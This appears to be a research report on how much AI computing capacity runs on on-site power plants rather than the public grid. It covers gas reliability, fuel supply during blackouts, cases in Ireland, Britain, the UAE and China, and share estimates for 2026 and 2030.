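Gas plants can be less reliable in cold weather. When planning for adequate supply, PJM counts a simple gas turbine at 67 percent of its nameplate capacity and a combined-cycle plant at 78 percent, because so many have failed together during peak demand. In March testimony, the consultant Goggin (2026) gave these figures and listed broken equipment, frozen gas wells and pipeline problems among the causes. At 67 percent, the 26-generator plant would count for 871 MW, which is less than its load.

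PJM's percentage reflects a regional fleet with many older machines, so it doesn't predict how one new plant would perform. An operator can protect a new plant better against freezing. But at the peak of Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, gas plants in PJM produced 62.8 GW, only 82 percent of the already reduced capacity PJM had credited them with, according to Grid Strategies. A campus plant that draws on the same gas fields could run short of gas in the same hours.

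### What operators have achieved so far

Public operating records for large islanded power systems are scarce, so most reliability figures are design targets. The designs Holbrook and colleagues have seen aim for 99 or 99.9 percent availability while islanded. The data center industry's standard is stricter. COMPASS gives 99.982 percent for Tier III, the second-highest grade, which allows about 95 minutes of downtime a year.

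COMPASS nevertheless rates on-site power as more reliable than the grid because on-site power is an independent source. The design targets suggest otherwise, as does RAND's report that developers prefer grid connections.

The best published record comes from a small site in Sparks, Nevada, where Crusoe runs modular data centers on solar panels and used electric-car batteries from the recycling company Redwood Materials. Crusoe (2026) reports that the power system was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months of continuous operation, which means it was unavailable for about 41 hours. Crusoe's cloud service reached 99.9 percent availability because it could use the grid as backup.

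These are a developer's own figures, and the site had a lot of storage for its load. Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center* describes a 1 MW project at launch, with 63 megawatt-hours of batteries, enough when full to run it for more than two and a half days without sun.

Crusoe is now expanding the site to 20 MW, nearly seven times its original computing capacity, and Redwood says the expanded site will use the same energy system. At 20 MW the batteries would last about three hours, which isn't enough for one night. Holbrook and colleagues report that the site has 12 MW of solar, but Latitude Media reports that the array covers 20 acres, which normally fits about 5 MW of panels, so the 12 MW may be the batteries' maximum output. With either amount of solar, the expanded site will need much more solar or a lot of grid power, and the 99.2 percent record won't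 apply to it.

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, explain why off-grid developers might accept lower reliability. They value lost computing at $2.40 per GPU-hour, a market rental price. At that price, raising uptime from 90 to 99 percent is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, but each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, is worth about a tenth as much as the one before. They found no location in the continental United States where avoiding lost computing would by itself justify the cost of 99.9 percent uptime on solar and batteries.

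The cost of running a campus on solar power depends heavily on bad weather. A site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at the first and 61 cents at the second, because the worst five days are much darker at the California site. The model uses typical weather years, which leave out extreme events, so a campus that met its target in the model could still fail during an unusually long dark spell.

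For islanded gas, Newkirk and colleagues assume enough diesel backup to power the whole facility. The diesel generators run whenever repairs or breakdowns leave the gas plant short of capacity. Without them, a gas island would need more spare gas generators to reach the same uptime.

### When the whole region loses power

An on-site gas plant can run only while gas keeps arriving, and some of the equipment that delivers the gas needs electricity. Gathering lines carry gas from wells to processing plants, which remove water and heavier liquids, and compressors push it down the pipeline. Many compressors burn gas from the pipeline, but others use electric motors. Processing plants, valves, sensors and control rooms also need electricity, and their backup power may not last through a long blackout.

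The February 2021 storm in Texas showed how failures in the gas and electricity systems can make each other worse. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), which presents the official inquiry's preliminary findings, reports that gas production sites lost power mainly because the weather damaged power lines and because grid operators cut off customers to protect the rest of the grid. Most of the gas facilities surveyed were not protected from those cuts because nobody had identified them as critical. Cutting their power reduced the gas supply, which left power plants with less fuel.

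The shortage began before the large-scale power cuts in Texas, though, which started on February 15. By February 14, 60 percent of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had already failed, lost output or been unable to start. Gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana fell by more than half compared with earlier in the month, according to Utility Dive. Frozen wells would have reduced the supply even if every gas facility had kept its electricity.

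The gas system has done better since. NERC found that it met record demand in January 2025 with only minor drops in production. FERC described the production declines during the winter storms of early 2026 as moderate. According to PJM, as cited in Goggin's testimony, national production still fell by 10 billion cubic feet a day during Winter Storm Fern, roughly a tenth of the total.

These later storms are better evidence about cold than about blackouts, because grid operators kept the main grid running through both winters and most of the gas system still had electricity. If the grid collapsed in mild weather, the wells would work but many of the pumps and processing plants would have no power. Listing gas facilities as critical customers helps when a utility is choosing whom to disconnect, but not when it has no power to send.

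### How long pipeline pressure would last

Gas would keep flowing for a time after the grid went down, because pipelines hold compressed gas, called linepack. Plants can draw on it until the pressure falls below what their turbines or engines need.

By a rough calculation, a 20-mile branch line, 24 inches across, would release about 9 million cubic feet of gas if its pressure could safely fall by 400 pounds per square inch. A 1,000 MW plant burns 8.3 million cubic feet an hour at the fuel use implied by the Nexus Hubbard contract, so the line could supply the plant for a little over an hour.

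A 100-mile main line, 36 inches across, would release about 100 million cubic feet of gas over the same drop in pressure. That would run the plant for 12 hours if nobody else used the gas and none flowed in. Other customers would use some, although the gas plants that supply the grid, normally among the largest users, would have stopped. Some gas would probably keep flowing in from wells and compressors that don't need the grid.

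A real campus could therefore keep running for anything from hours to much longer, depending on the gas system upstream. A site that depends on an electric compressor station could lose gas pressure the same day. One near a large gas field with gas-driven compressors might run for as long as the gas processing plants did. Even a firm transport contract doesn't guarantee fuel if too little gas enters the pipeline.

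A campus could also run short of water. Some turbines, including the Mitsubishi FT8 MOBILEPAC, inject water to limit nitrogen oxides, and many cooling systems evaporate water. If the local waterworks lost power, a campus without its own wells or storage might have to cut its load even if it had plenty of gas.

### Keeping fuel on site

Holbrook and colleagues list several ways to protect the fuel supply, including a second pipeline connection, stored liquefied natural gas (LNG), and generators that can also burn another fuel, usually diesel. A second connection helps if one branch line breaks, but it helps much less in a regional blackout if both lines get their gas from the same fields and processing plants.

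A plant with LNG stored on site could run without pipeline gas until the LNG ran out. LNG takes up about 1/600 the volume of natural gas, but a 1,000 MW plant would still need about 2.5 million gallons a day, or more than 17 million gallons a week. The site would also need equipment to turn the LNG back into gas, and backup power for that equipment.

LNG kept power plants running across New England during a storm in late January 2026. For several days, all gas-fired generation in the region relied on scheduled LNG deliveries into the pipelines, according to Power Magazine. But that LNG reached the plants through the pipeline network, so the storm didn't test on-site storage at a single campus.

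Dual-fuel generators would use about 1.7 million gallons of diesel a day for the same load, assuming they burn it at the same rate as backup generators. The operator wouldn't have to buy a second set of machines, but would still need the same tanks and truck deliveries. ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) says some Texas power plants now keep extra fuel on site in case gas runs short, so this is practical at ordinary power plants.

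The amount of backup on site shows which failure a developer is preparing for. Pandey and colleagues describe an air permit application from Nexus for 613 MW of gas engines and 152 MW of diesel generators. The diesel generators could replace seven of the thirty gas engines during repairs, but only about a quarter of the plant's gas capacity if the gas supply stopped.

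## Is any AI compute off the grid outside the United States?

Probably very little AI compute outside the United States is off the grid. The best candidate is a campus in Dublin where the first 60 MW of gas-fired power was due by the end of 2026. In Britain, developers are still seeking permission for much larger gas-powered campuses. Stargate UAE, OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi, appears to depend on the national grid, and so do the best-documented Chinese sites with direct wind or solar supply.

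In November, BloombergNEF counted 181 GW of gas plants proposed alongside data centers, of which about 16 GW were outside the United States. In March, it put operating on-site gas at 2 GW worldwide, according to Bloomberg Law, and in June Thomas found almost exactly that much in the United States alone. The two totals aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that few large plants were running elsewhere this spring.

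The 16 GW includes data centers unrelated to AI, as EconoTimes points out. It leaves out wind and solar farms wired directly to data centers, which matter most in China. Because BloombergNEF relies on public information, it could also miss private plants in countries that publish little about them.

The table applies the same tests as for the American campuses.

| Site | Size | Dedicated supply | Grid connection | Hours or days without the grid? | Months without the grid? |
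|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure DC, Dublin | 110 MW plant | Gas, first 60 MW due by end of 2026 | Planned | If running | If running |
| Quest Park, England | 720 MW of IT power | Gas | Expected around 2034 | Not built | Not built |
| M40 campus, England | Unknown | 270–350 MW gas plant | Unknown | Not built | Not built |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW, first 200 MW due in 2026 | Gas and solar plants that sell to the state buyer | Almost certainly | Depends on backup | No evidence |
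| Zhongwei, China | Unknown | 500 MW of solar, with 1.5 GW of wind to follow | Yes | Unknown | Unlikely |
| Lingang undersea site, Shanghai | 24 MW planned | Offshore wind | Yes | Depends on its diesel | Unlikely |

### Ireland

On December 12, 2025, Ireland's energy regulator, the CRU, published new rules for connecting data centers, ending a de facto moratorium, according to Pinsent Masons' *New Irish data centres must generate power back into national grid*. A new data center must now have generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that match its import capacity. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) says that sites above 10 MVA must also add new renewable generation equal to at least 80 percent of their annual demand. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that they have six years to meet this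 requirement.

A data center could follow these rules, with a plant as large as its load, and still lose power when the grid fails. A "nearby" plant may be connected to the data center only through the public grid. A battery can match the import capacity in megawatts but run out after a few hours. The renewable generation can be anywhere in the country, so it helps only while the grid is working.

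Under the proposal that led to the decision, set out in CRU's *New Electricity Connection Policy for Data Centres*, the plant must also take part in the electricity market. That should keep the machines in regular use, which is good preparation for an outage. But in a national shortage, the grid may need their output at the same time as the data center.

Ireland's rules cover only data centers that want a connection to the electricity network, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). Mondaq's *CRU proposed decision paper on large energy users* had criticized the earlier proposal for not dealing with "islanded data centres" (those off the grid) or new gas connections.

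Pure DC, a data center developer, came close to being off the grid in Dublin. Pritchard, of the generator supplier AVK, recalls Pure DC telling his company, "We may never get a grid connection" (Computer Weekly, *Pure/AVK self-powered Dublin datacentre dodges grid constraints*). The two companies announced a 110 MW on-site microgrid in March 2026. It is bridge power, because it can support the campus before "full integration with the national electricity system" (Pure DC and AVK, 2026). The word "full" leaves open the possibility of a small grid connection in the meantime.

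Much of the Dublin plant was still to come when the announcement called the system launched. *Europe's first 110MW data centre microgrid launches in Dublin* (Tracey, 2026) describes three energy centers of 30 MW each, with the first two starting by the end of 2026. These total 90 MW, and the other 20 MW of the 110 MW may be batteries. If the first two centers are running, they could support at most 43 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's usual ratio, about half as much as the Vantage site in Sterling, Virginia. A low estimate should leave the campus out until someone confirms that it has started.

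The campus could remain able to run without the grid after it connects. DataCentreNews UK's *Pure Data Centres builds 110MW Dublin microgrid for AI* (2026) reports that the microgrid is meant to work alongside a later grid connection, so the plant should stay in place. Whether it could still power the whole campus would depend on how much computing Pure DC adds.

### Britain's temporary gas plants

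The British government wants 6 GW of AI data centers by 2030, according to HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). The country has about 2 GW of data centers of all kinds today, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The covenant, published on October 28, offers developers faster grid connections if they meet tests on energy costs, local benefits and security. Projects that the government judges "exceptionally strategic" may also generate their own power on site, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a connection.

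No project can use this offer yet. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) describes the framework for temporary generation as still to be developed. The government hasn't defined "strategic" or "exceptionally strategic" either, but it intends to have the criteria in use by mid-2027, according to BCLP's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026).

BCLP, a law firm, finds it odd that the government wants to control temporary plants tightly, and suggests officials may fear that the plants will become permanent. If the final rules require a campus to shut its plant once it is connected to the grid, the campus would then depend on the grid. American developers face no such general rule, and BloombergNEF warns that they may have an economic incentive to keep running plants they meant to be temporary.

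Data center developers are seeking gas connections without waiting for the covenant. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has found about 117 active cases, from first enquiries to formal applications. A connection typically takes six months to two years, according to the gas networks' trade body. *Pipe dream* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports both figures and adds that seven data centers had secured connections by April, for 15.4 terawatt-hours of gas, probably per year.

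At the 40 to 50 percent efficiency he assumes, that gas would generate 6 to 8 terawatt-hours of electricity, an average of roughly 700 to 880 MW. This is about enough for one very large campus, though for some of the seven the gas may be only for backup.

Eastern Eye's *Britain's AI Boom Faces Climate Backlash as Data Centres Turn to Gas* gives about the same amount of energy for more than 100 requests, but describes it as electricity rather than gas. GridteamAI's version is more plausible, because the gas would supply less than 9 MW of electricity per project if spread over 100 projects, far too little for the campuses developers are proposing. Eastern Eye also reports that officials and energy experts at a conference in Glasgow accepted that some sites may burn gas long term.

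The largest known proposal is Quest Park in Bedfordshire. The UK government's *QuestPit Data Centre Campus s35 Direction* (2026) describes up to four buildings with about 720 MW of IT power. Planning documents show the campus running entirely on gas until 2034 because of grid delays, according to a Telegraph story relayed by the Egyptian news site El Balad. Data Center Map's *Quest Park Data Campus* describes a grid connection combined with on-site gas, with a long-term capability of around 1 GW. Both accounts could be correct if the campus runs on gas alone only until it is connected to the grid.

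At the covenant's efficiency target for new sites, 720 MW of IT power needs about 940 MW in total. If the 1 GW were all gas, only about 6 percent would be spare to cover repairs and failures, so the campus would need more generators or less computing to run reliably on its own. The government's direction lets Quest Park use the planning route for nationally significant projects but doesn't grant planning consent.

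At another proposed campus, near the M40 motorway, it is less clear whether the gas plant would be the main supply or a supplement, because we don't have the campus's total load or import limit. *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction* gives the plant a capacity of 270 to 350 MW and the existing gas pipeline connection a capacity of up to about 900 MW. An ordinary gas plant turns 35 to 50 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity, so the pipeline could probably feed the whole plant. *New wave of UK data centres to run on gas* (Largue, 2025) reported that AVK also has a deal to put Rolls-Royce gas engines in microgrids at four English data centers.

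A place in Britain's grid connection queue is currently weak evidence that a data center will connect. Data centers in the queue account for about 73 GW, while Great Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW. Ofgem has proposed that data centers above 40 MW post refundable security of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, according to Legal 500. That is several times the $50,000 per megawatt in Texas's Batch Zero, and a developer that posted it would almost certainly intend to use the grid.

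### Mainland Europe

The evidence on mainland Europe is too thin to classify any campus. BloombergNEF's review covers how several countries ration grid capacity. Grid operators in Germany favor mature projects, Spain ranks applications by sustainability, and the French utility EDF also considers price when it tenders sites. Developers that don't get capacity have a reason to build their own power plants, but this isn't evidence that any have.

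Pure DC and AVK called the Dublin microgrid Europe's first large one for a data center. If they are right, nothing comparable was operating in mainland Europe in March. But this is a marketing claim, and the companies could easily have missed a site that nobody advertised, so the amount of off-grid AI compute on the mainland is better treated as unknown than as zero.

### Who will power Stargate UAE?

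Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW cluster inside a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with the first 200 MW due in 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. The wider campus will draw on nuclear, solar and gas power.

Abu Dhabi is building power plants with AI data centers in mind. One is Al Dhafra, a 1 GW gas plant due in 2027. MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector* (2025) reports that another project pairs 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a steady 1 GW. MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants* (2024) cites an industry source who said the gas plant would back up the solar project.

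These plants appear to supply the public grid rather than a private campus. Al Dhafra's owner, Taqa, has a 24-year contract to sell the plant's power to Ewec, the state company that buys electricity for the emirate, according to the energy newsletter MEES. Zawya's *TAQA and EWEC announce financial closing for the 1 GW Al Dhafra* reports that Taqa's transmission business will build the grid infrastructure to carry the extra power to new users. An Ewec executive also told The National (2025) that Al Dhafra would help bring more clean energy into the grid, which a plant reserved for one campus couldn't do.

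If the first 200 MW of computing starts on schedule, it will need electricity before either new plant is due, most likely from the existing grid. Nuclear power must also come over the grid, because the country's only nuclear plant, Barakah, is far from the campus.

Aigazine's *OpenAI Building UAE AI Site With 1GW Power Capacity* claims that the Abu Dhabi campus is unlike OpenAI's other projects because it has on-site generation. That can't be right as stated, since OpenAI's Abilene site has 360 MW of its own turbines. But a private plant is legally possible in Abu Dhabi, which issues "self-supply" licenses for plants that serve their owner, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). A license for the campus, or a satellite image of turbines inside its fence, would be much better evidence of on-site generation than Aigazine's account.

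For now, Stargate UAE is best classified as grid-supplied. The new plants would be large enough to make it islandable if a dedicated line and suitable controls connected them to the campus, but no public document describes such an arrangement. With that connection, full batteries could carry 1 GW for 19 hours, and the gas plant could take over after that.

Elsewhere in the Gulf, Chambers says on-site gas plants and batteries are emerging as an option for data centers. It also expects Saudi Arabia's AI sites to be among the largest loads the country has ever connected, which suggests their developers plan to use the grid.

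### What direct supply means in China

China's version of on-site power is "green power direct connection", in which wind, solar or biomass plants supply an industrial user over a dedicated line instead of the public grid (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection*, 2026). Caixin Global's *As Renewable Power Goes Unused, China to Expand Direct Plant-User Model* (2026) reports that officials had approved 99 such projects with 34.1 GW of capacity by April. That capacity is twice BloombergNEF's total for gas outside the United States, but it covers every industry, and the share for data centers isn't known.

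The policy's main aim is to use more renewable power. Early this year, Chinese grids could not take 8.5 percent of the available wind power and 9.2 percent of the solar. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the government wants data centers in the west to use some of this surplus, and that the country's largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia. None of this requires a data center to disconnect from the grid.

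The most important case is Zhongwei, in Ningxia, where four dedicated lines run from a solar farm to data centers without passing through the public grid, according to The Next Web's *China wants its green power wired straight into the data centre* (2026). But the 500 MW solar farm is also connected to the grid, according to pv magazine's *China Datang brings online 500 MW solar farm* (2026). If both links are live, the data centers are connected to the grid through the farm, much like an American data center beside a power plant.

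The data centers must have had another source of electricity before the direct supply began in February 2026. Global Neighbours' *China's AI boom is rewiring its power grid* reports that more than 65 percent of the park's electricity already came from green sources by 2025.

Techstrong IT describes one new AI data center in Zhongwei as powered "entirely" through a direct connection to renewables. That may be true of its electricity contracts or its yearly total, but it is unlikely to be true every hour. A desert solar farm produces about a fifth of its rating on average, so the one serving this data center would average around 100 MW and produce nothing at night. Supplying a steady 100 MW through a 14-hour winter night would take 1,400 MWh of storage.

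Datang, the state power company behind the solar farm, is adding 1.5 GW of wind and some storage, and the wind farm was due to connect to the grid in September. The combined plants could power a large campus in good weather. To power it for months with the grid disconnected, they would also need grid-forming inverters and enough storage to cover the longest period of little wind and sun. There is no public evidence of either.

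A small data center off Shanghai shows that a "direct" wind connection can still involve the public grid. The site, at Lingang, opened in May with a planned capacity of 24 MW and a "direct offshore wind connection", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) reports that it can also draw on the onshore grid and has backup diesel generators. Although a cable connects the site to the wind farm, its operator buys the wind power through the state grid at the standard commercial rate, more than double what it would cost to buy directly. In a grid outage, the site might run on wind and diesel, if its controls allow it, until a calm lasted longer than the diesel supply.

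Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, can't be classified as on or off the grid. Satellite evidence indicates that its buildings are in use, but doesn't show whether their power comes from the public grid, a nearby wind farm or both.

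## What share of AI compute does this come to, now and by 2030?

At the end of November 2026, about 6 percent of the world's AI computing capacity ran mainly on its own power plants. About 4.5 percent could have carried its normal load for months without the public grid, and perhaps two thirds could have kept going for at least a few hours. By 2030, the share that could run for months may be between 4 percent and about a third. Where it falls in that range depends largely on whether campuses keep their power plants after they connect to the grid.

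### Putting the figures in the same units

In each share below, the numerator and denominator are both facility power at full load on the same date. Published figures need converting to this measure first, because trackers count nameplate capacity, SemiAnalysis counts IT power, and the best-known world total counts chips sold rather than chips running.

The ratio of firm output to nameplate capacity varies by project. Each of Meta's Socrates plants may deliver 200 MW from about 307 MW of generators, a ratio of 0.65, and the plans for Project Jupiter and GW Ranch have almost the same ratio. According to Thomas, the cloud company Nebius has ordered 328 MW of Bloom fuel cells with about 250 MW guaranteed, a ratio of 0.76. The 200 MW example from Pandey and colleagues has a ratio of 0.85. The lowest ratio partly reflects permit limits, so 0.76 is a sensible middle value.

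For the world total, the central value is the 50 GW estimated earlier, with a range of 40 to 65 GW. The low value is based on two possible reductions to the 56 GW obtained by scaling up last year's chip sales. That figure assumes a facility draws 2.5 times the rated power of its chips, but Epoch AI elsewhere describes the ratio as roughly two, which would reduce the total to 45 GW. Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers delays of one or two quarters between sale and operation, which at the current growth rate would reduce 56 GW to 48 or 41 GW. The high value allows for the possibility that Epoch AI's campus list covers less than a third of the world's AI compute instead of the estimated 46 percent.

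There are three ways to estimate how much AI load runs on on-site plants:

- Adding up the known sites gives 2.3 GW: 1.74 GW at Colossus 2, 0.4 GW at Meta's Socrates buildings and a little over 0.1 GW at the Vantage site in Virginia.
- Cleanview's figures for operating plants, just under 4 GW in October and 4.9 GW in November, give 2.6 to 3.3 GW. This leaves out the backup plants at Abilene and Colossus 1 and multiplies the rest by 0.76.
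- The 3 GW of IT power that Holbrook and colleagues report comes to 3.6 to 4.2 GW with cooling and losses.

The central value of 3 GW is in the middle of the Cleanview range. The other two methods set the low and high values.

Backup power is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI finds that backup generators can usually cover a data center's peak load but increasingly fall well short of it at the largest AI sites. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many of the AI data centers Meta builds for itself, including Prometheus, have no backup generators. Meta aims for only 99 percent uptime at these sites. The backup shares in the table are therefore assumptions, and the share is lower for the large, new campuses on Epoch AI's list than for everything else.

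| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI capacity, facility power (GW) | 40 | 50 | 65 |
| Firm output divided by nameplate | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Facility power divided by IT power | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| AI load running on on-site plants (GW) | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Listed campuses with backup for their full load | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Other AI data centers with backup for their full load | 60% | 80% | 95% |

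### Four shares for late 2026

The low end of the range in the last column combines the least favorable values and the high end combines the most favorable ones, so the true share is unlikely to be near either end. The backup calculation uses a world total of 50 GW throughout.

| Definition | Low (GW) | Central (GW) | High (GW) | Central share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site plant is the main supply | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 6% | 3–11% |
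| Could carry its normal load for months | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 4.5% | 1–11% |
| Has no grid connection | 0.4 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 4.5% | 1–11% |
| Could carry its normal load for at least hours | 24 | 34 | 43 | 68% | 48–87% |

The central values for running for months and for having no grid connection are equal because the same three sites meet both definitions. Nearly every large campus that can run without the grid today has never been connected to it. That will change as campuses connect to the grid and keep their own power plants.

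The low value for compute that could run for months leaves out Colossus 2, because its power plant has little spare capacity at peak. The low value for compute with no grid connection counts only Meta's Socrates buildings, because the evidence on the other two sites dates from May and June and a utility could have connected them since.

These shares measure power, but measuring computing instead would change them very little, judging by Colossus 2. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, or 16 million if chips take a quarter to install. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the total would reach 38 to 48 million by late November. Colossus 2's 1.475 million would be 3 to 4 percent of that total, compared with its 3.5 percent share of power.

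The on-site share has probably risen this year, but it isn't clear by how much, because the two earlier counts differ by a factor of two. In March, Bloomberg Law reported that BloombergNEF had counted 2 GW of on-site gas plants operating at data centers worldwide. S&P Global reported that its 451 Research group had counted only about 1 GW, at six sites. After conversion to firm output, those counts were 2 to 4.5 percent of an AI total that was then around 34 GW. The share is now 6 percent, so on-site power has at least kept up with a very fast buildout.

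### How the choice of total changes the share

The 3.6 to 4.2 GW from SemiAnalysis's figure is the load on power plants running in late 2026, and it is 7 to 8 percent of 50 GW. Dividing it by the 30 GW that Epoch AI published in January would give 12 to 14 percent, but that total only covers chips sold through 2025, and the plants supply many chips sold since then.

The next table keeps the capacity that could run for months fixed at the known sites and changes only the total.

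| Total | Size (GW) | Share that could run for months |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers of all kinds, worldwide | 120 | 2% |
| All AI chips, late November 2026 | 50 | 4.5% |
| AI chips in the United States | 36 | 6% |
| Chips sold through 2025 (wrong date) | 30 | 8% |
| Five leading AI developers | 20–25 | 9–11% |
| The 99 campuses on Epoch AI's list | 20.4 | 10% |
| The five largest campuses, by IT power | 4.4 | 35% |

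The US figure assumes that the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI capacity, which is its share of the compute added since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The last three rows leave out the Vantage site, which has no known AI tenant.

The total for the five developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) is the least certain. Epoch AI believes they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share has likely grown since, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole. The table uses a share of 40 to 50 percent of the world's current AI compute. It also includes all of Colossus 2 in the developers' total, although Cursor and others use part of it.

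A third of capacity at the largest AI campuses and 2 percent of data center capacity could both be correct estimates of how much can run without the grid. For frontier AI, the most useful figures are probably the 4.5 percent of all AI chips and the roughly 10 percent for the leading developers or listed campuses.

### How much depends on Colossus 2

Colossus 2 accounts for 77 percent of the capacity that could run for months. Without it, that capacity falls from 4.5 percent of all AI chips to 1 percent. No other input changes this share as much.

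The campus could drop out if a court ordered its turbines off or if a stricter test were applied. At a ratio of 0.76, the 1,775 MW of turbines that regulators counted in July would have a firm output of about 1,350 MW. That would cover most of the range for the campus's average load, 1,050 to 1,400 MW, but only 78 percent of its peak. The company may have added turbines since July, which would raise the firm output.

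The load is also growing. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW of IT power in 2027, or about 2.1 GW with cooling and losses. If SpaceXAI installed those chips without adding generators, the campus would need a grid connection to run all of them, much as Abilene does now. About one in five of Epoch AI's site estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. If the true load at Colossus 2 were 1.4 times the estimate, the turbines couldn't meet its peak demand even with every unit working.

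The next most important input is the on-site computing that nobody has located. The known sites have about 1.6 GW of IT power, but Holbrook and colleagues report 3 GW for the United States. The missing 1.4 GW could include the first buildings at Stargate Frontier and the large plant that Cleanview said opened with almost no media coverage. SemiAnalysis may also count some computing at Abilene. If all 3 GW could run for months, the share would be as high as 8 percent.

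The world total matters less. Raising it from 40 to 65 GW lowers the share from 5.7 to 3.5 percent. Using a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.4 for cooling and losses at Colossus 2 lowers the share by only half a percentage point.

### The forecast for 2026

In June, Thomas forecast that operating on-site generation at American data centers would grow from 2 GW to between 2.8 and 3.2 GW by the end of 2026. By October 21, Cleanview reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June, so by Cleanview's count the total had already passed the forecast.

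The total proved more accurate than the list of projects behind it. Thomas expected 400 MW from Meta's Socrates plants, 126 MW from EdgeConneX and 300 to 400 MW from a Nebius data center in Vineland, New Jersey. The Socrates plants started roughly on time. EdgeConneX's plant may have started too, but nobody has confirmed it.

Microsoft had agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing at Vineland, in nine stages. Seven of those stages depended on a gas plant that was supposed to start in 2026. Nebius struggled to get an air permit for the plant and turned to fuel cells, but it isn't clear that they are running.

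The extra capacity came from sources the forecast hardly allowed for. Colossus 2 gained an estimated 475 MW of turbines between May and July, and a large plant elsewhere started up almost unnoticed. The manufacturer data support a lower total, around 3 GW, which would make the June forecast almost exactly right, so the forecast was either accurate or too low. One six-month forecast is limited evidence, but it suggests that unexpected additions can outweigh delays when companies can truck in turbines within weeks.

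### What could be running by the end of 2027

Thomas's range for the end of 2027 is 5 to 13 GW. The high figure requires every project with a signed tenant to meet its schedule, and the low one assumes widespread delays like Vineland's. If the November figure of 4.9 GW is right, the total had nearly reached the low end a year early.

The high end looks too optimistic, because two Stargate projects account for 5 GW of it. Project Jupiter's 2.45 GW of fuel cells probably won't reach full power until mid-2028 or later. Without Jupiter, the maximum is about 10.5 GW, and reaching that would still require all of Stargate Frontier's 2.58 GW and a thousand engines at Monarch.

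Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site IT power to more than double every year for several years. It would then grow from 3 GW at the end of 2026 to at least 6 GW at the end of 2027, which would need about 10 GW of nameplate capacity. This is close to the top of the revised range.

If firm output is 0.76 of nameplate capacity, 5 to 10.5 GW of nameplate capacity provides 3.8 to 8 GW of firm power. If AI's total power capacity keeps growing 1.9 times a year, it will reach about 95 GW by the end of 2027, and on-site plants could supply 4 to 8 percent of it. At that growth rate, on-site power could double in a year without its share rising much.

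The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's data total 9.1 GW of IT power. Two of them, Stargate New Mexico (Project Jupiter) and Colossus 2, rely on on-site power plants and account for 36 percent of that capacity, about the same as the on-site share of today's top five.

### How much on-site power by 2030?

The forecasts and calculations for 2030 differ by more than a factor of four. The table converts each one to the facility power that on-site plants could supply.

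| Basis | On-site load in 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|
| Forecast by DiChristopher and Staines | 22–32 |
| 30% of the plants in Cleanview's latest total | 26 |
| 30% of the plants in Global Energy Monitor's total | 43 |
| Everything in SemiAnalysis's order book | 57 |
| SemiAnalysis's IT power doubling each year from 3 GW | 62 |
| Just over half of new US data centers from 2028, as SemiAnalysis expects | About 100 |

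DiChristopher and Staines (2026), writing for S&P Global, give the most cautious figure, for data centers with a power plant beside them. The next two rows use the historical success rate for proposed American gas plants, about 30 percent of which eventually operate, according to Thomas in remarks relayed by Human Progress. That rate comes largely from plants built to sell power to the grid. It could be higher for AI companies, which are in more of a hurry and can pay more, or lower, because their developers also propose the same capacity at several sites. Global Energy Monitor's 189 GW total includes many more early proposals than Cleanview's 115 GW.

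Holbrook and colleagues track 75 GW of equipment orders, which is firmer evidence. They don't say where all the equipment will go, and some of it will end up at failed projects, but buyers have four more years to place orders.

The 100 GW figure depends on a very aggressive view of demand. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. If annual additions grow at a steady rate, they will total about 215 GW from 2027 through 2030. The International Energy Agency expects the whole world to add only 120 GW of data center capacity by 2030.

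Their on-site forecast is the demand left over after the grid has supplied all it can. They estimate that the country is adding about 15 GW a year of power that grid planners can count on, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade, and other customers need some of it. This method makes the forecast very sensitive to its inputs. In 2029, for instance, new demand would be about 59 GW. If the grid could supply 20 GW, on-site plants would have to supply the other 39 GW. If demand were 10 percent lower, the on-site amount would fall by 15 percent.

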